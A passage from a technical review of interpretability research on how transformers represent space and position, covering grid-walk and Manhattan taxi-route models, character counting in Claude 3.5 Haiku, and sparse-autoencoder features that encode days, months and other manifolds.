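*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models in this work, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. The researchers trained them further on descriptions of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, then asked for descriptions of other locations. Models given coordinates as text were best at recalling the descriptions they had seen. Models given a continuous encoding of position, in which nearby places have similar inputs, did better in regions left out of training. Overlapping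 codes should bring this benefit, but here the researchers built the overlap into the input.

Before this extra training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored below descriptions drawn at random from the training set. Their low scores aren't strong evidence of poor geography, because the score compares wording, and even a random listing is worded like other listings. Chu and colleagues found spatial organization when they probed the retrained models, but it's unclear how much of it was there before the extra training. The largest model tested in these studies for maps that arise from ordinary language training alone is still Llama-2-70B, from 2023.

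## Transformers trained on routes: when good navigation comes without a good map

Llama 2 learned geography incidentally, from text about every subject. Researchers can control the training data much more tightly by training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, only on routes. They then know exactly which map the model should have learned, and can compare that map with the model's activations and with the directions it gives.

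### Three models on a small grid

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained three models with the GPT-2 small architecture (124 million parameters) on walks around a 4 × 4 grid. A walk alternates between node names and compass directions, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". Every walk uses new random names, so a model can't store one map in its weights and has to work out each grid from the walk itself.

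The *Foraging* model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps by predicting each next direction and node. The other two models had to give a shortest path between two nodes after reading a walk. *SP-Hamiltonian* read walks that visit all 16 nodes exactly once. *SP-Random Walk* started as a copy of the trained *SP-Hamiltonian* and was trained further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps. During training, these two models were scored only on the path they gave, not on predicting the walk.

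| Model | Accuracy on its own task | Accuracy on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Over 96% after 30 steps | 98.3% of next steps on 5 × 5 grids; 100% on returning to the start after visiting every node |
| SP-Hamiltonian | 100% | 3.6% on straight paths across a 5 × 5 grid; 0% with walks of any other length |
| SP-Random Walk | Over 97% | 42.2% on 5 × 5 grids; 17.4% on 6 × 6 grids |

The Foraging model's accuracy falls from 100% after two or three steps of a walk to 71% after about 11, then rises above 96% beyond 30. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the model first relies on going back the way it came, then switches to a map once the walk has revealed enough of the grid. Going back is always legal, and the node it leads to has already appeared in the walk. But even at the start, the preference for going back was only 0.114 *logits* (the scores that a model converts into probabilities),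 which makes reversing about 12% more likely than a typical alternative. This rule may therefore not fully explain the perfect accuracy at the start.

### The Foraging model's map, layer by layer

In the first three of the Foraging model's 12 layers, the activations at node names carry only a noisy sense of position. At layer 1, a linear probe for a node's coordinates has an R² of 0.15. By layer 7, a PCA plot shows the grid, with the first two components running along its two axes. The probe's R² levels off at about 0.93 at layer 8. (Baumgartner and colleagues used 500 examples per layer and don't say whether they held any out. But a probe that was merely overfitting should have scored well at layer 1 too.)

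They also call the coordinate system "genuinely Cartesian" because the probe's directions for the two coordinates are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about −0.04. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in the model's 768 dimensions would typically be about as close to a right angle. The PCA plot is more convincing because it was made without using the true coordinates.

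By layers 11 and 12, the map has disappeared, and nodes cluster by which moves are legal there. The four central nodes, where every direction is open, form one cluster, and each corner has its own. This clustering is useful for choosing the next move, but a researcher who plotted only the last layer would miss the layout the model had built a few layers earlier.

The shortest-path models show no such clean grid. In PCA plots of SP-Hamiltonian, nodes that mirror each other across the grid's horizontal midline nearly coincide, similar to the folded maps in small networks. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of the training walks. The model's answers contain the correct nodes, so it must still distinguish the mirrored ones, presumably along directions that the plot leaves out. SP-Random Walk has a noisy grid through its middle layers that collapses into columns by layer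 12.

### Removing the direction tokens

To test when the model can use its map without the past directions, Baumgartner and colleagues set the activations of all past direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer, then ran the rest of the model. They left the node names and the final direction intact. The Foraging model had to complete loops such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", where the answer is "aa".

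For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when the researchers removed the directions in the early layers, but 100% when they removed them at layer 8 or later. By then, the information from the directions had moved to the remaining tokens. For a simple step out and back, accuracy was already 100% when they removed the directions at layer 2. The answer to that task is the node before last, which several attention heads (the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens) retrieve in layer 1.

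The shortest-path models recovered only gradually as the researchers moved the intervention to later layers, and they depended on the direction tokens throughout. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep recomputing position from the route instead of using a stable map. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because zeroing a direction token at layer 8 removes everything the model has stored there by then, not just the word "EAST". A model that kept its map at the direction tokens would also fail the test, and the PCA plots would not show that map because they cover only the node names. The two kinds of model also had different tasks.

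In another intervention on the Foraging model, the researchers took the first layer's output at a final direction, such as "EAST", and inserted it into a different walk that ended in another direction. In 97.4% of trials, the model then named the node that lay in the inserted direction on the second walk's grid. The first layer therefore passes on a direction to move, not a particular node. But no one shifted a node's activations along the probe's coordinates to see whether the predicted neighbours changed, so it is still unproven that the model uses the coordinates themselves.

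### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used one fixed map of Manhattan, a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. They used the start and end points of real taxi rides to build three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. They trained a separate transformer on each set.

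On new pairs of origins and destinations, the models gave valid routes 96–99% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. On ordinary test routes, nearly 100% of each model's top predictions for the next move were legal.

Legal moves are weak evidence of a map, though. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. Small error rates also add up, so if one move in 1,000 is illegal, about 9% of 90-move rides contain an illegal move.

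So Vafa and colleagues devised tests that examine longer continuations. The *compression* test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so the model should accept the same ones. The *distinction* test uses routes to different places and checks whether the model accepts continuations that are legal from one place but not the other. They also ran a detour test, in which they sometimes replaced the model's chosen move with the legal move it ranked lowest, while keeping the destination reachable.

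| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides, 10% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

The two shortest-path models are clearly fragile. The random-walk model is much better, and the compression test it is scored on is stricter than it looks. The researchers sample 30 continuations after the first route, and the pair fails if even one move in them has a probability below 1% after the second route. Thirty continuations of 80 moves contain 2,400 moves, so if one move in 3,000 fell below the threshold at random, only about 45% of pairs would pass.

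### A map drawn from the model's directions

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They fixed every intersection at its true location, generated 6,400 rides and followed them move by move. They drew the real street for each legal move. For an illegal move, they added a false street labeled with the move's compass direction, leading to whichever nearby intersection let the ride continue legally for longest. They limited the length of false streets and allowed only one street in each direction from an intersection.

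The random-walk model's map was full of false streets. Some pointed in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers added wrong directions to valid routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that transcription errors alone couldn't explain the flaws in the model's map. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that the model gave near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

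However, the control leaves out another kind of error. Suppose a taxi is at intersection A, where no street leads north, but the model's activations place it at B, eight blocks to the east, where one does. The model outputs "north" and continues correctly from the intersection just north of B. The algorithm keeps the taxi at A, so it needs a false street labelled "north" that fits the rest of the ride. If the distance limit allows, the best choice runs about eight blocks *east*, to that same intersection. A model with a perfect map that sometimes misplaces the taxi would therefore produce impossible streets like those Vafa and colleagues found. A random wrong label in a valid route distorts the reconstructed map less, because one short false street usually accounts for it.

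### Inside the random-walk model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the activations of the same random-walk model. For each intersection v, they averaged the activations across visits and subtracted the overall average, which gives a direction uᵥ. On new rides, matching layer 18 activations to these averages correctly identified 99.6% of intersections on at least 90% of visits. Given the activations and a possible move, a linear probe correctly predicted the next intersection 89.2% of the time, even from intersections left out of the fit.

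They then tested whether the model uses its represented position. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are both one move from the destination but need different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at X, they changed the activations h at layer 11 to

h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X.

In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would be right from T. It never chose that move without the change, and did so in 8% of cases when the change used a random intersection's direction instead of T's.

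The rides go wrong because the 4,516 intersection directions overlap, another case of superposition. They share 1,600 dimensions, and most of their variance lies in 244. When the signal for the true intersection weakens and noise grows, the activations can match a wrong intersection better, or support moves that are legal only there. This happens mostly when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of rides in a test like the one used to reconstruct the map, but they account for 57% of that test's illegal moves.

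Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, a pattern Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. This overlap makes errors less harmful, because if the model confuses two such intersections, its next move is still legal.

Beckmann and colleagues also inspected the activations for 146 pairs of routes in the compression test. In every pair, the activations after both routes identified the correct shared intersection, although 94 pairs failed the test. The failures arose later, during the long continuations. Keeping the routes fixed and moving the destination farther away lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167.

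Strengthening the signal for the true position after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of successful detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. These gains support the explanation that the model loses track of its position, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. The stronger signal may only partly correct this, or the model may have other problems too.

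### Layouts from activations and layouts from behaviour

A map drawn from a model's routes reflects the streets the model has stored, its estimate of where it is, its choice among legal moves and the randomness of sampling. An error in any of these can put a false street on the map. Beckmann and colleagues were able to separate some of these factors. They found a *goal compass*, a pair of directions in the activations that represents the bearing from the current intersection to the destination. When they removed it, over 99% of the model's moves were still legal, but the share of long rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

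A map recovered from activations avoids this mixture, but it can overstate what the model has learned. Beckmann and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections from their directions with an R² of 0.988. On a network with the same design and random weights, the same method scored 0.53 and 0.47, probably because rides through neighbouring intersections have similar origins, destinations and moves. So about half the variance can be explained without training the network. The model demonstrably uses the identity of an intersection and the bearing to the destination, but Beckmann and colleagues say they haven't shown that it uses the coordinates.

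Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, make a related objection to probes. If several descriptions of the world can be decoded from a model's activations, a probe can't show which one the model relies on. Instead of probing, the researchers trained models on small new tasks and looked at how the models generalized. On simple lattice problems and the board game Othello, the models tended to treat different states alike if they had the same legal moves. This grouping is similar to the clusters in the Foraging model's last layers and to affordance packing. Beckmann and colleagues' results suggest that it can coexist with an accurate map.

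Ordinary language models can also have a representation without being able to use it well. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open models can encode new meanings defined in a prompt but have difficulty using them in simple tasks. Someone who needs reliable directions should therefore care about the model's behaviour, because an accurate internal map is little help if the model loses track of the current location.

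### Which routes teach a map

A model can give good directions with very little information about the streets. On a regular grid where every street is open both ways, any sequence of three moves north and two moves east is a shortest path to a destination three blocks north and two east. A model can therefore always give a shortest path on this grid by tracking only the remaining distance in each direction. It would need to represent which streets meet at which intersection only if a street were missing.

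The taxi models trained on shortest paths seem to have learned something like this. Beckmann and colleagues used each model's compass to steer it and measured how far it strayed from the chosen bearing.

| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Next intersection decoded | Typical compass error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° |
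| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° |

The compasses are of similar quality, but the maps aren't. (The first column is probably too pessimistic about the shortest-path models. In a separate test on the first one, a fitted probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, while the method based on averages managed only 53.9%.)

Shortest paths rarely show what to do after a wrong turn, so a detour puts models trained on them in situations that their training rarely covered. Random walks reach each intersection by many routes and leave it in different directions, including away from the destination. To predict the next move well, a model trained on random walks has to track which intersection it has reached and which streets leave it.

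The amount of data is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. The random-walk model trained on about 4.7 billion tokens, fewer than the about 8.4 billion used for the noisy shortest-path model, which has the same architecture. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a model trained on tournament games scored 0.00 on compression and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98.

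The part of the data that the model has to predict probably matters too. SP-Random Walk had random walks in its input, but training scored only its shortest paths, and it still depended on the direction tokens. It had also started from SP-Hamiltonian's weights, so we can't tell whether the scoring or the starting weights caused this dependence.

Transformers can also form a global layout without training on varied routes. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), transformers that learned only the individual connections of a graph often arranged its nodes according to the graph's overall structure, much as the small grid network did with its lists of neighbours. They could have stored the connections as a simple lookup table, and it is unclear why they didn't.

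A map can also take much longer to form than good short-term predictions. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller model as it trained on random walks. After 1,500 updates, its intersection directions indicated exactly the right set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, but only 9% of intersections could be identified reliably, and only 3% of long rides stayed on real streets. After 300,000 updates, 99.6% of intersections could be identified reliably, and 95% of long rides stayed on real streets.

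Some of the original model's errors may therefore come from training too briefly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one. They also trained one model to predict its own next activations from its current ones and the next move, which encourages it to summarize the route so far instead of looking back at earlier moves. They report that this model gave valid routes for 98.7% of new pairs, compared with 97.0% for ordinary training, and that the false streets on its reconstructed map were sparse and mostly local.

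Beckmann and colleagues scored these two models with the original test code. Both stayed on real streets more often than the first random-walk model, but their compression scores of 0.556 and 0.523 were little or no better than its 0.524. Their activations identified almost exactly the same share of intersections as the first model's. They lost their place less often on long rides, at 0.24% and 0.56% of steps, compared with 1.52% for the first model.

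## Character position in a line of text: a coarse code in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A taxi model has to track which intersection it has reached. A language model continuing text wrapped to a fixed width has a one-dimensional version of this problem, because it has to track how full the current line is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, explains much of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

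The model receives tokens without their character counts, and it has to infer the line width from earlier lines. In the researchers' main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which with its space would take the line to 51 characters, so the model should output a *newline* (the character that ends a line) instead. The word "tin" would fit, because it would take the line only to 46.

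Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model put newlines in the right places with high probability.

### Ten features for 150 counts

The researchers started with the 10 million features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Both re-express a list of activations x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

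Each direction d belongs to one feature, and z is that feature's activation.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged each feature's activation at every character count and found ten features whose average activation rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two features were active for most counts, and the ranges were wider later in the line.

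This is a coarse code in one dimension. If the features were only on or off, their 20 edges would divide the line into stretches of seven or eight characters on average, which is too crude for the task. Their graded activations give finer precision, because the relative activation of two overlapping features changes as the character count rises. A reconstruction from the ten features alone came close to the model's average activations for all 150 counts.

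### The count lies on a curve

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985. This fit does not by itself show that the activations move steadily along a single direction as the line fills up.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count and applied PCA to the 150 averages. A straight line would need only one component, but it took six to capture 95% of the variance. The averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. The probe still works because a weighted sum of several wavy components can rise steadily, as it can for positions around a loop.

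The error is also large enough to matter here, despite the high R². If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would leave a typical error of about five characters. A separate set of 150 probes, one for each count, also had a typical error of five.

A curve helps because it leaves more room between neighbouring counts. Suppose a model has to place 150 counts so that no list of activations is longer than 1. It could space them along a straight line from −1 to 1 or around a circle of radius 1. It could also add a faster ripple to the circle, using four activations,

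(cos t, sin t, cos 5t, sin 5t)/√2,

where t goes once around the circle as the count goes from 1 to 150. The table gives the distance between the activations for two counts.

| Arrangement | Counts 1 apart | Counts 15 apart | Counts 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.013 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Circle | 0.042 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| Rippled circle | 0.151 | 1.48 | 0.83 |

Neighbours on the rippled circle are 11 times as far apart as on the line, so small disturbances from whatever else the activations represent are less likely to confuse them. (A full circle also puts count 150 next to count 1, which an open curve avoids.)

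A drawback of the ripple, shown in the last column, is that it places counts 30 apart closer together than counts 15 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder version in Haiku, which they call *ringing*. As two counts move apart, their similarity falls, becomes negative, then rises again. They got the same pattern from a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest. Crowding many ordered values into a few dimensions is therefore enough to produce the ripples.

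Ringing also affects the recovery of a layout. Comparing distances assumes that places farther apart in the world have activations farther apart, but on a rippled curve this holds only for nearby places. MDS on these distances would return a curve in several dimensions, and reducing it to one dimension could put the counts in the wrong order. A researcher can still recover the order by following the curve from each count to its nearest neighbours.

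### How attention heads compare the count with the width

To find the space left in the line, the model has to compare the character count with the line width, which it does with attention heads. At each token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and takes its inner product with another list, called a key, from each earlier token. The larger the inner product, the more information the head brings from that earlier token to the current one.

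In Haiku, each newline token represents the length of the line it ended. The representations of these lengths lie on a second curve, like the one for the character count. Some attention heads, called "boundary heads", rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly greater line length. As a result, these heads attend strongly to the newline when the current line is nearly full.

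A circle shows how this works. With 150 counts around it, each character takes up 2.4 degrees. If a head turns the count forward by five characters, its score for count c and width w is

cos(2.4° × (w − c − 5)),

which is highest when five characters remain, at any width. Two straight lines can't do this, because an inner product of one-dimensional quantities only multiplies them. A count of 45 on a 50-character line would score 45 × 50 = 2,250, and a count of 100 on a 150-character line would score 15,000, even though it has 50 characters left.

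Gurnee and colleagues checked this by passing the probe directions for counts and widths through a boundary head's query and key weights. Before this step, the cosine similarity between a count and a width never exceeded about 0.25. Afterwards, each count had a similarity close to 1 with a slightly larger width. The weights of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

One boundary head isn't enough to determine precisely how many characters remain in the line. The first head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, and its output changes most between 0 and 10 and between 15 and 20. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output moves almost along a single line, but their sum follows a two-dimensional curve on which all the values are evenly spaced. Together, the heads represent the number more precisely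 than any one of them does, just as overlapping circles on a plane represent a position more precisely than a single circle.

Several attention heads also work together to produce the count itself. Each of five heads in the first layer roughly estimates the count from the number of tokens since the last newline, then adjusts the estimate for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. One of these heads attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. In the first layer, too, each head's output is nearly a straight line, and only the sum of the outputs is curved.

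Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along directions nearly at right angles. The model can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't with a flat boundary. On real text, this boundary gave a score of 0.91 for predicting newlines, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The score is the probability that a randomly chosen newline position ranks above a randomly chosen position without one.)

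### Changing the count inside the model

The probes and PCA plots show that the count is decodable and map-like. To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the directions that carry it from one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

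The second test was more specific. At the end of the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activations for the true count, 42, and added those for another count, c:

a_new = a_old − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

The researchers substituted a different character count in three early layers, at the last two tokens, and kept the two tokens' counts consistent with each other. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activations that carries the count was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution for the number of characters remaining, in two dimensions, also controlled the newline.

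Studies of place names and routes mostly lack this kind of evidence for coordinates. When the researchers moved the model to a different point on the recovered layout, its output changed as expected for that point. This evidence is limited because they illustrate the substitution on only one sentence, whereas they measured the removal across many texts.

The researchers also changed the count indirectly, by diverting the heads' attention. In listings of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark a place to start counting from. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the line's length, drew some heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. The model originally gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most lowered this only moderately, but a few, mostly related to code, lowered it a lot. Strings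 that diverted more attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

### What came from neurons, features and subspaces

Gurnee and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their explanation of how the model counts because the attention heads contributed four times as much to the count. None of the main results came from examining individual neurons.

| What they examined | What it showed |
|---|---|
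| Learned features | Broad, overlapping ranges of count, width and space remaining |
| Subspaces found by PCA | The shape of the curve, and the directions to change in interventions |
| Probes combined with attention weights | How heads build the count and compare it with the width |
| Individual MLP neurons | Not examined |

The older methods still apply, but to different units. A learned feature's responses can be mapped in the same way as a hidden unit's, and passing probe directions through a head's weights corresponds to reading a city's weights in the Alberta networks. A map of a single number in the residual stream would be much less useful, because the axes of the residual stream have no special status. The study could explain most of the counting without MLP neurons, but this doesn't show that those neurons carry no information about the count.

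Probing without the features failed at first because the researchers began with quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of count and width. Looking at features one at a time didn't work well at first either. The researchers saw dozens that seemed to be vaguely about newlines and couldn't tell one from another by reading the passages that activated them. The features' roles became clear only on artificial text with known counts and widths.

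T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same code in open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. It found similar curves, and hill-shaped features whose peaks were spread across almost the whole line. Automatically written descriptions of these features often missed their link to position.

| Model | Best R² of a probe for the count | Newlines predicted correctly |
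|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 62.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.491 | 63.9–75.1% across Gemma 3 sizes |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 12.3–19.7% across GPT-2 sizes |

The probe's R² doesn't reliably predict performance. The smaller Pythia model has a slightly higher R² but predicts far fewer newlines, and Gemma-3-4B has a low R² although its family does well. Every line in this test had the same width, so the character count and the space remaining always added up to about 150, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other. T-Tech didn't intervene on the activations, so the result is better evidence that the curve exists in other models than that they use it.

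### One quantity, many features

The ten count features make a tidy set, and crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges. But Gurnee and colleagues found three features that covered roughly the same counts, from 20 to 45. One was active at all line widths, another preferred wide lines, and the third preferred positions near the end of the line. Someone who found only the third might label it "end of a short line" and miss that it is part of a code for position.

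Training a sparse autoencoder encourages such splitting, because it penalizes having many features active at once. Suppose a quantity lies on a circle of radius 1, and n features point in evenly spaced directions around it. If only the nearest feature may be active, the largest squared error is sin²(180°/n), which is 0.5 for four features, 0.15 for eight and 0.02 for 24. With enough features, the autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the circle well while keeping just one active at a time. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that small autoencoders trained on a circle can slightly reduce their loss by having each feature cover an arc. Using features for the circle may leave fewer for rarer concepts.

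Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how this works out in Llama 3.1 8B. (A *manifold* here is a smooth shape, such as a curve or surface, on which the activations for one concept lie.) They distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture.** A few features span the whole shape and are active together everywhere on it.
- **Shattering.** Each feature covers its own small part of the shape, with almost no overlap.
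- **Dilution.** Many partly redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

Researchers trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the model's layer 19 activations and counted how many features it took to reconstruct each shape. It took well over as many features as the shape has dimensions, so they concluded that current autoencoders dilute shapes by spreading each one across many features.

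The example of years in a sequence shows that one of these features can be misleading on its own. Some features responded to the last digit of the year, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A researcher who saw only the first kind might conclude that the model doesn't represent when things happened, but the two kinds together identify the year. The "north unit" raised the same problem, although here the researcher's own tool created the unit.

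### Days and months on a circle

Researchers can work around the splitting by grouping features before interpreting them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and the plot for another showed the months.

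They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got 8 and 10, about what random guessing would give.

For the intervention, they fitted a probe that maps the activations for day number α to the point

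(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

They replaced this point with the one for another day and set the activations outside the circle's plane to their average. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as effectively as replacing all of the layer's activations. Two dimensions therefore carried nearly all the information about the day that the task needed.

The plane found from the grouped features also worked more consistently across layers than a probe fitted directly. Both came from layer 8 of Mistral. At that layer, the probe shifted the model's preference from the original answer to the new one slightly more than the plane did, with average logit differences of −2.58 and −2.01 respectively. Two layers earlier, the probe had almost no effect (0.03), while the plane still gave −2.32.

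### Finding the whole shape without knowing it

Grouping features by direction can miss parts of a code, because two features that cover different parts of a curve needn't point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues look at which features are active together instead. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and to −1 if it isn't, then fit the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j. Two features tend to be active together when Jᵢⱼ is positive, as in capture, and exclude each other when it is strongly negative, as features for 20 and 120 characters would. Either pattern may mean the features describe the same quantity, so the method groups features with strong links of either sign.

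In a test on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature, these links clearly separated the three concepts, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. The similarity of the features' directions did not separate them. The test is small, and the researchers had chosen the nine features using the correct labels. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in science. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable, because features that respond to several things blur the links.

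A recovered curve can also be smoother than the representation. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, point out that the activations for the seven days of the week give seven points, and the researcher draws the curve between them. Engels and colleagues had found some evidence for the curve between those points, since "very early" on a day moved the activations towards the previous day and "very late" moved them towards the next.

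Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving them equally far in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

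Moving the activations steadily around the circle in an early layer changed the model's output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. The same movement near the output changed it more smoothly, which helps explain why earlier experiments had suggested a continuous circle. The order of the days on the circle is real, but the space between them doesn't seem to represent times of day.

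Character counts require much less interpolation, because text supplies activations for every whole number up to 150. The typical error is five characters, so neighbouring counts overlap heavily. The same test would still help show whether the model treats the count as continuous. If it does, moving the activations steadily along the curve in an early layer should steadily change the remaining space implied by its behaviour. If the ten features correspond to ten separate states, the implied space should change in about ten jumps.
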